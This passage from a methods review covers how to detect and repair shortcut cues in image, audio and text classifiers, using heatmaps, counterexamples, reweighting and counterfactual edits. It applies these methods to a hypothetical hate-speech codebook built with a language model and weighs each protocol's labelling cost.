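Sometimes the clusters reflected an unplanned feature. On tissue slides, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some images and appeared in only one class. Delzer and Bender treat this as a distraction from the cue they had planned, but it could have been a useful discovery for a developer looking for unknown cues.

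### Heatmaps that highlight unused cues

A bright spot on a heatmap doesn't prove that the classifier relies on that part of the image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in *Feature salience*. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In a second version, half of each had one, and in a third, none did. Networks trained on the first version had learned the shortcut, because their score for ranking dogs above cats (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

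Clark and colleagues then applied five heatmap methods, including relevance propagation with the same settings as in the study of the horse pictures. All five highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it, and even when no training picture had contained one. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the heatmaps highlighted that area, while its usefulness as a cue in the training data explained at most 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-finding filter, which doesn't use the network at all.

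This doesn't overturn the finding about the horse pictures, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used the heatmap to form a hypothesis, then tested it by removing the tag and pasting it onto other pictures.

### When nobody suspects the cue

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations can help a developer find a shortcut without knowing what to look for. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and made some of the classifiers rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

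On hand X-rays with the tag, a faulty classifier's heatmaps were fairly similar to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag, scoring 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But a sound classifier's heatmaps also resembled that ideal, scoring 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer could easily mistake it for a faulty one. The methods didn't reliably reveal reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

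A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without it. On those X-rays, the similarity between heatmaps from the faulty and sound classifiers ranged from 0.35 to 0.75. By the paper's scale, the lower values mean the heatmaps were quite different, but a developer usually has no sound classifier to compare against.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew it might rely on a misleading cue. One group saw heatmaps, and another saw the training pictures that had most influenced a decision. A third saw the results of concept activation, which measures how much a feature the user has chosen, such as stripes, affects the classifier's answers. The table shows the median ratings.

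| Explanation | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, with warning | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

People who weren't warned did not clearly reject the faulty classifier, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only people who saw concept activation clearly rejected it. All three explanations still lowered the faulty classifier's median rating from 4 to 3, but a rating of 3 is undecided, and a team under pressure to finish might release the classifier anyway.

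Other papers reach more optimistic conclusions. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages heatmap values over meaningful regions of many pictures, and reports that this revealed shortcuts that hardly affected accuracy.

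### Turning explanations into words

A list of recurring features is easier to check than hundreds of heatmaps. Bolaños and colleagues produce such a list for their audio classifiers. Their program silences short segments of a clip, or replaces them with noise, and measures how the classifier's output changes. It keeps the most important 10% of the clip, and six audio-language models describe what they hear. A language model then summarises each audio-language model's descriptions of 30 clips per class as five concepts. The program keeps a concept if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

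The method found three of the four shortcuts, listing laughter as a concept for applause and speech for cars and liquids. For birds, it listed only "continuous sound" instead of wind, so a person would have to investigate further. It correctly listed no clock for the dog classifier. But it also listed "explosion" and "beep" for an applause classifier trained without laughter, so a reviewer would have to rule out some false leads. The researchers attribute these to models that misidentified applause and music that was cut off abruptly.

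The quality of explanations is itself hard to measure. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) tested explanation methods on recordings where the exact locations of the relevant sounds were known. One common quality score measures how much a model's output changes when the supposedly important parts of the input are removed. On drum recordings, the method that ranked best on this score ranked worst when checked against the known locations.

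In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang instead compare items from different classes that the network puts in the same class, and search its internal representations for features that could explain why. On the forum, these might be hateful posts and harmless news items that the classifier flags for the same reason. Nobody has to name a cue, but the method requires correctly labelled items that include some the classifier gets wrong. It also describes the shortcut only as a set of numbers. These can guide retraining, but the political scientist can't tell from them that the problem is the name.

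### A placebo test for proposed rules

When adding a rule to a codebook raises a model's score, the gain may have little to do with the rule's content, because irrelevant prompts can also raise the score. A simple check would be to replace the rule with an irrelevant one of the same length and form. This is a suggestion, since no published study appears to have run the test on a development loop.

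Suppose the model proposes the rule "when a post names the minority and its tone is unclear, label it hateful". The political scientist could write 19 placebo rules, such as "when a post names a month and its tone is unclear, label it hateful". She would add each of the 20 rules to the codebook separately and score the result on independently labelled posts not used to choose the rule. If the proposed rule were no better than the placebos, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. The placebos' average gain would also show how much of the improvement had nothing to do with the rule's content.

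This test would catch useless rules but not shortcuts. The rule about the minority's name would probably beat every placebo on ordinary forum posts. To catch it, she would have to repeat the comparison on counterexamples, where a rule based on the cue should do worse than the placebos.

### What can remain undetected

The table compares what each method requires at the start and what it leaves for a person to do.

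| Method | Required at the start | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-breaking test | A suspected cue | Finding or editing suitable items |
| Concept activation | A suspected cue and examples of it | Deciding whether its influence is a mistake |
| Placebo test | A proposed rule | Writing placebos and testing the rule on counterexamples |
| UNMASK | Labelled texts; a language model lists the candidates | Deciding which confirmed patterns are unintended |
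| ShortcutProbe | Labelled items that include the classifier's mistakes | Working out what the shortcut is |
| Heatmaps, SpRAy and audio descriptions | No cue or list of candidates | Noticing the cue and confirming it with another test |

Some cues would escape most of these methods. UNMASK can't detect a cue that nobody can write as a simple test of the text, such as a topic or a writing style, and this probably includes part of the house style that identified fake news. Adebayo and colleagues found that both heatmaps and concept activation can miss a subtle visual cue such as a blurred background. If the language models that propose candidates and judge edits make the same mistake as the classifier, they may not detect it.

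A development loop can also remove the evidence needed to find a shortcut. Only 10 harmless forum posts contain the minority's name. If the political scientist has accepted the classifier's "hateful" label for all 10, her data no longer include any post that contains the name and is labeled "not hateful". UNMASK's check for counterexamples would have nothing to examine, and ShortcutProbe would find no mistakes of this kind to compare. Independent labels would restore those posts as counterexamples.

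All of these studies tested classifiers trained in the usual way, not codebooks that people revised over several rounds. Tests based on edited posts should be the easiest to apply to a codebook because they need only the classifier's answers. Relevance propagation needs the network's internal values, which a team using a commercial language model normally can't access.

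## Ways to remove or prevent a shortcut and how well they work

Suppose a test has confirmed that the political scientist's classifier relies on the minority's name. Retraining it on the same labels would probably produce the same shortcut. Most repair methods therefore require extra information from a person, such as which part of a post shouldn't matter.

### Marking what the model should ignore

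In explanatory interactive learning, the model shows a person its answer and the parts of the item that most influenced that answer. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) distinguishes three cases. If the answer and the reasons are both right, the person does nothing. If the answer is wrong, the person corrects it. If the answer is right for the wrong reasons, the person marks the parts that the model should not have used.

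Teso and Kersting's procedure, CAIPI, turns a person's marks on irrelevant words into training examples. The model selects an item, often one it classifies with low confidence, and a separate program explains the answer by estimating how much each word contributed to it. The person marks the irrelevant words. For each marked word, CAIPI makes one or more copies of the item that keep the label but replace the word with something else. The model trains on the item and its copies, and the cycle repeats. Teso and Kersting warn that explanations from the first few rounds can be very bad and may confuse the person, so they suggest hiding them until the model has improved.

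Developers can also penalise the model for using the marked parts. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, use a version of an earlier formula, the "right for the right reasons" loss:

loss = label error + λ₁ × Σ (A × slope)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

The first sum covers every part of every item. A is 1 if the person marked that part as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The slope measures how fast the model's log-probabilities change when the part changes slightly. For example, a slope of 3 adds 9λ₁ to the loss if the part is marked and nothing if it is unmarked. The last term keeps the model's weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

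Schramowski and colleagues tried both methods on small pictures of clothing with decoy pixels that were misleading in the test pictures. Without corrections, a network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and either three copies or the penalty raised it to 85%. A program simulated the user and marked every irrelevant pixel correctly, so these figures show what perfect feedback can achieve.

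The researchers also applied the penalty to the horse pictures with the copyright tag. The network stopped relying on the tag, but its accuracy on test pictures fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss is expected if the tag also helps the network classify the test pictures.

Their work on sugar beet leaves shows how such a loss in accuracy can mislead a team into rejecting a useful correction. A network classified leaves as healthy or diseased from images that recorded many wavelengths of light, but it relied partly on the gel under the leaves. The penalty lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 99% to 95%. When the researchers replaced the background with the average colour of the training images, the uncorrected network scored 50% and the corrected one 82%. With a different replacement colour, the scores were 81% and 87%.

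CAIPI would be less effective on the forum, because the cue appears mainly in one class. If the political scientist marks the name in all 90 hateful posts that contain it, and the program adds one copy of each that leaves out the name, hateful posts rise from 1% to 10% of the posts without the name. But 90% of the posts with the name are still hateful, so the name remains a strong cue. She would also need more harmless posts that contain the name, which CAIPI doesn't produce from correctly flagged hateful posts.

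The penalty acts on the model directly, but it can also fail. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) tested several penalty methods with a known shortcut variable. When a method failed, the correlation between the model's predictions and that variable approached 1.

Marking hundreds of items is also slow work for an expert. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues instead have the expert write a short description of each class. GPT-4o then flags which highlighted regions of an image are irrelevant, and the penalty applies to those. They tested this on knee X-rays in which a hospital tag appeared on 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst rose by 16 percentage points, and overall accuracy didn't fall. The gain for that group was 20 points with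 GPT-5 and 9 with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

All these methods require a cue that a person can locate and mark, such as a tag or a name. A writing style is much harder to mark.

### Asking whether an altered item has a new label

In counterfactual knowledge distillation, as Bender and colleagues describe it, a generator changes a picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer. A person then says whether the correct label has changed as well, and no one has to mark or name a cue.

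One classifier labels people in photographs as "blond" or "not blond", and it uses gender as a cue because the data include few blond men. When the generator edits a picture to change the classifier's answer from "not blond" to "blond", it at first changes the make-up and leaves the hair alone. A human reviewer labels the altered picture "not blond", and it is added to the training data with that label. After retraining, the generator has to change the hair colour to change the classifier's answer.

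The method has its own measure of progress, called feedback accuracy:

feedback accuracy = altered pictures whose label really changed / all altered pictures judged

If the person agrees that the label changed in 150 of 200 altered pictures, feedback accuracy is 0.75. A shortcut can make ordinary validation accuracy high, but feedback accuracy falls when the generator can change the classifier's answer by altering only the cue.

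On the forum, a language model could rewrite harmless posts until the classifier flagged them. If it did so by inserting the minority's name, the political scientist would keep the label "not hateful". Her data would then include harmless posts that name the minority, which CAIPI fails to supply. Bender and colleagues expect the method to work on other kinds of data but have tested it only on images.

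The results depend on the quality of the answers and the choice of generator. In most of the experiments, a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation gave the answers instead of a person. A person gave them only on the simplest dataset, the red squares on dark or bright backgrounds, and with a weaker correlation than in the main tests. The person's answers improved the classifier, though less than the second network's did, and random answers reduced it to chance level. On tissue slides, the generator that Bender and colleagues chose raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three others left it unchanged or lowered it.

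### Retraining on balanced groups

Another approach keeps the existing items but groups them by label and cue and changes how much each one counts in training. The forum has 90 hateful posts with the name, 10 hateful posts without it, 10 harmless posts with it and 890 harmless posts without it. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all 1,000 posts, so the 20 counterexamples make little difference.

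Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise the largest value of (average loss in group g) over all groups g

The program gives more weight to groups with high loss as training goes on. A classifier that only flags the name gets every post wrong in two of the four groups, so it fails completely under this method.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of the network, on the same number of items from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already represent the intended concept and that the last layer gives the cue too much weight. On the forum, it could use 10 posts from each group, or 40 in total.

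Both methods need group labels, which record whether each item contains the cue, so that the program can identify the items in the small groups. A text search can find the minority's name in seconds. Someone would have to label a less obvious cue by hand, and an unknown cue can't be labelled at all. Patterns found by a program can sometimes replace hand-assigned group labels, as UNMASK showed on online comments. But if the political scientist has accepted the label "hateful" for all 10 harmless posts with the name, one of the groups is empty and neither method will work.

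DFR can also reduce accuracy when it has very few labelled images per group. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues) tested it on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured bandages appeared on half of the benign lesions but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. Before correction, one network correctly classified 33.5% of the images in its worst group. DFR lowered this to 20.6% with 25 labelled images per group and raised it to 73.0% with 200.

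Ahsan and colleagues' method re-expresses the network's internal values as a larger set of more specific features and switches off the ones associated with the bandages. It reached 74.9% with 25 images per group. On an older network it reached only 52.8%, and DFR overtook it once both had 100 images per group.

### A comparison with very few counterexamples

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods on data with strong cues and few counterexamples. Four of their five datasets had 1,000 images each: the coloured squares, faces with a watermark, faces with blond or other hair, and tissue slides from two hospitals. Each of these came in two versions, one where both classes had a rare group of images that contradicted the cue and one where only one class did. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth dataset had 1,507 images of egg follicles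 at two stages of growth, with size as a natural cue.

The comparison also included two methods that locate the cue in the network's internal values. P-ClArC finds a direction in those values that corresponds to the cue and removes it. RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups, with correct group labels given to the methods that need them.

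| Dataset (classes with a rare group) | Uncorrected | Counterfactual distillation | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (both) | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares (one) | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Watermark (both) | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Watermark (one) | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
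| Blond hair (both) | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond hair (one) | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Tissue slides (both) | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Tissue slides (one) | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Average | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

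Counterfactual distillation ranked first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. On the second version of the tissue slides, it reduced accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered slides but couldn't tell what had gone wrong, partly because judging them requires a pathologist's knowledge.

DFR often had little to learn from its 32 retraining images because the networks had usually memorised them already, so the loss was close to zero from the start. Its developers recommend using new images, but Delzer and Bender gave every method the same data. RR-ClArC was very sensitive to its settings. With group labels from clustering heatmaps, it scored 68.8% on the follicles, worse than no correction.

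With most of the methods, it was hard to choose between corrected versions of a classifier. If a rare group has only two validation images, a classifier with an even chance of being right about each has a one in four chance of getting both right, so about five out of 20 such classifiers would look perfect on that group. For P-ClArC on one of the blond-hair datasets, the setting that did best in validation did not do best in the final test. A team with only a few known counterexamples may therefore be unable to tell whether a repair has worked.

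The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Both authors also worked on the 2025 paper that presents counterfactual distillation, and five of the method's nine scores here are identical to scores in that paper, so the two papers aren't independent tests. DFR scored 73.3% on the follicles in the earlier paper and 82.7% in this one, so differences of a few points between methods may mean little. The network that acted as the expert had also learned from balanced data that no other method received. The comparison is good evidence that new counterexamples help when few exist, but only for images and with a nearly perfect expert.

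### Edited examples and new shortcuts

Researchers working on text have tried to stop models from relying on unintended cues by having people edit the training examples. A person changes a text just enough to change its label, and the model trains on both versions. As *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) explains, the hope is that two nearly identical texts with different labels will direct the model to the difference that matters.

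*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that training on edited sentence pairs improved results on other datasets, but no more than training on a similar number of ordinary new examples. In some cases, the edited pairs made models less robust on examples designed to be difficult. According to the paper, edited examples are still useful for testing.

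*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers an explanation. Suppose an item has two features that belong to the intended concept, r₁ and r₂, and a cue s. An editor who changes only r₁ produces pairs that differ by

z = (change in r₁, 0, 0)

The cue and r₂ are the same in both versions, so neither can explain the change of label, and the model may learn to rely on r₁ alone. For example, in language inference, if editors always create a contradiction by adding a negation word, the model will rely on negation. The paper shows that under some conditions, training with the edited examples leads to more errors than training without them.

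The political scientist might turn hateful forum posts into harmless ones by deleting the slurs. The classifier would stop relying on the name, but it might then miss hateful posts without slurs.

Later work tried more varied edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes, which in some settings worked better than manual edits. *CORE* (2022) used a program to find related texts and GPT-3 to edit them. Training on these edits worked better than training on human-edited film reviews when models were tested on other collections of opinions, perhaps because people's edits were less diverse.

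There is little direct evidence that removing one shortcut strengthens another. The 2021 analysis and the warning by Gururangan and colleagues about deleting contradictions that contain "no" make this danger plausible, but the analysis concerns neglect of a relevant feature and the warning is an argument about the data. If all the harmless posts the political scientist adds are festival announcements, "festival" could become a cue for harmless posts. After a repair, she should test for new cues as well as the old one.

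### A protocol for the forum

Most of these repairs require retraining a network, and some require access to its internal values. If the political scientist uses a commercial language model with a codebook, she can usually change only the instructions and examples, so she has more reason to keep the shortcut out of the codebook.

Suppose she is developing the codebook on her 1,000 posts and wants to apply it to 200,000 archived posts from the same forum. The steps below combine precautions with some supporting evidence, though apparently no study has tested them together.

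Before she sees any model output, she labels 200 random posts herself so that she can measure progress from one round to the next. Crowd workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions agreed with it far more than unaided workers did, so her later labels may partly reflect the model's judgement.

Laura Dietz's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* makes a broader argument for labelling first. According to the paper, a person who only verifies a language model's scores for other systems' answers adds little independent signal, because people tend to anchor on what they see and may approve it blindly. If developers then feed the person's corrections back to the model, this bias contaminates the signal they were relying on to correct it.

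Dietz bases this on earlier research and reports no experiment of her own. "Little" may be too strong when mistakes are easy to see, since the students who labelled German tweets rejected about 30% of the suggestions. She also notes that labelling without help is slow and tedious, and that two people may interpret the same guidelines differently. She would prefer experts to decide which pieces of information matter and have a model search for them. On the forum, the political scientist could decide that it matters whether a post attacks someone and whether its writer endorses the attack, and the model could check each post for both.

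She also needs a sealed test set, which nobody uses to revise the codebook. It could contain 300 random posts from the archive and 100 counterexamples. About 30 of the random posts would be hateful, so a measured recall of 0.9 would have a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. To find 50 hateful posts without the name in the archive, she would have to read about 4,500 posts that don't contain it. She could instead edit existing posts, removing the name from hateful ones and adding it to harmless ones. She and a colleague would then label all 400 posts independently, to catch edits that changed the meaning.

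Once she has used the test results to revise the codebook, the sealed set becomes development data and she needs a new sealed set. She can label the first set herself, but colleagues who haven't seen the model's output should label any replacement.

In each round, she reviews random posts as well as those with low confidence. In Koebler and colleagues' knee X-rays, the hospital tag appeared in 2% of the images on which the network was least confident, 25% of random images and 56% of those on which it was most confident. Someone who reviewed only the uncertain images would rarely have seen the tag. These figures are for images with the cue, not for counterexamples, and in other studies uncertain items have included many counterexamples. Reviewing both kinds of post protects her in either case, but most of the random posts will have correct labels.

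Before she accepts a proposed rule, she looks for posts that it would mislabel. For the rule that labels a post hateful if it names the minority and its tone is unclear, she can search for the name and read 20 of the 100 posts that contain it, which gives her about a 90% chance of seeing at least one harmless post. If she read 20 random posts from the whole forum instead, her chance of seeing a harmless post with the name would be only 18%. She should also look for hateful posts that the codebook would miss, which is harder because she has no word to search for.

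The best evidence for adding counterexamples is the experiment with patches on car pictures, where they reduced the shortcut much more than extra training without them did.

Finally, she records every label she changes after seeing a suggestion, with the old label, the new one and the reason. A colleague who hasn't seen the model's output rechecks 50 of these posts, plus 50 on which she and the model agreed from the start, since both may have made the same mistakes. If the colleague mostly agrees with her original labels on the changed posts, the model has probably been influencing her.

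### What the protocol costs

The table adds up the work for six rounds and ten proposed rules.

| Task | Posts to read or edit |
|---|---|
| Label 200 posts before seeing model output | 200 |
| Edit 100 posts to make counterexamples | 100 |
| Have two people label the 400 test posts | 800 |
| Review 50 random posts in each of six rounds | 300 |
| Read 20 matching posts for each of ten rules | 200 |
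| Recheck 100 labels | 100 |
| Total | 1,700 |

At a minute per post, this would take about 28 hours. Unaided crowd workers in the New York study took 54 seconds per quote, so a minute is a reasonable guess, though editing may take longer. Each new test set would add about 15 hours.

Labelling the original 1,000 posts by hand would take only 17 hours, so the protocol is worth using only if she also needs labels for the archive, which would take more than 3,000 hours by hand. A team with less time could start with the unaided labels and the search for counterexamples to each rule, which together take less than seven hours.

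### Test sets that grow with the prompt

Some tools build a test set during development instead. *Data-Model Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) describes a system in which a language model invents difficult inputs, and the user marks bad responses and explains what is wrong with them. The system then generates three similar cases, suggests a change to the prompt and runs the revised prompt on every case collected so far. Another language model, which has seen the user's earlier labels, gives each new response a first rating.

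Twelve university students used this system and a simpler one to write moderation policies for campus comments and restaurant reviews, with up to ten minutes for each. The simpler system let them edit prompts and enter their own test cases, but it didn't generate cases or suggest changes. After each task, the students labelled 20 real comments that had not been part of the session.

| Measure | Simpler system | Growing test set |
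|---|---|---|
| Average number of test cases | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Average length of the prompt, in words | 82 | 112 |
| Students whose prompt included a concrete example | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Students whose changes had no effect on the 20 comments | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Average F1 on the 20 comments | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The improvement in F1 is encouraging but uncertain, since a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the two systems performed equally well (p = 0.088). The systems also differed in several ways, so the growing test set may not have caused the gain. Students were more confident that the AI would behave as they intended when they used the full system (p < 0.01), so the evidence that their confidence increased is stronger than the evidence that their prompts improved.

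A growing test set keeps every failure the user has found, so the user sees immediately if a later change to the prompt breaks something that used to work. The students also said that concrete cases helped them decide where the category's boundary should be.

However, such a test set has serious weaknesses as a measure of quality. The user labels each case after seeing the model's response and then revises the prompt until the model gets the cases right, so a high score is expected. The cases are also generated by a language model, which may never produce the counterexamples that matter. Students complained that the generated cases were too similar, and one worried that some users would stop thinking for themselves and leave the ratings to the AI.

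The similar cases are a particular concern for shortcuts because the system instructs the model to keep whatever triggered the original failure and vary the context. These cases check whether the failure happens again, but don't show where a new rule would go wrong. If the trigger were a hateful post with the minority's name, the new cases might all be hateful posts with that name. Lee and Kahng could add a second set of posts that contain the name but have a different correct label.

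The political scientist could use both kinds of test set, the growing one to check whether a revision had broken anything and the sealed one to measure how good the classifier was. Lee and Kahng kept the two separate in their study by scoring the prompts on 20 outside comments.

### Is expert approval enough?

As a simpler safeguard, Co-DETECT recommends adding only rules that a domain expert has verified. This adds little work and would stop some bad rules, probably including the false one about logic puzzles.

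But an expert can easily approve a rule that creates a shortcut, such as the one about the minority's name and an unclear tone, if it fits the examples on the screen. Approving a codebook also doesn't show the expert what is missing from it, such as the topics that GPT-4's list left out in the study of policy interviews. Even with a good rule, the classifier may be poor because the model may rely on the minority's name when applying the rule.

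None of the studies described here measured how many more bad rules a search for counterexamples would catch than expert approval. The search still needs an expert to decide whether each post is hateful. Checking the 20 matching posts would take the political scientist about 20 minutes per rule, and she would judge the rule by its effect on real posts as well as by how it sounds.
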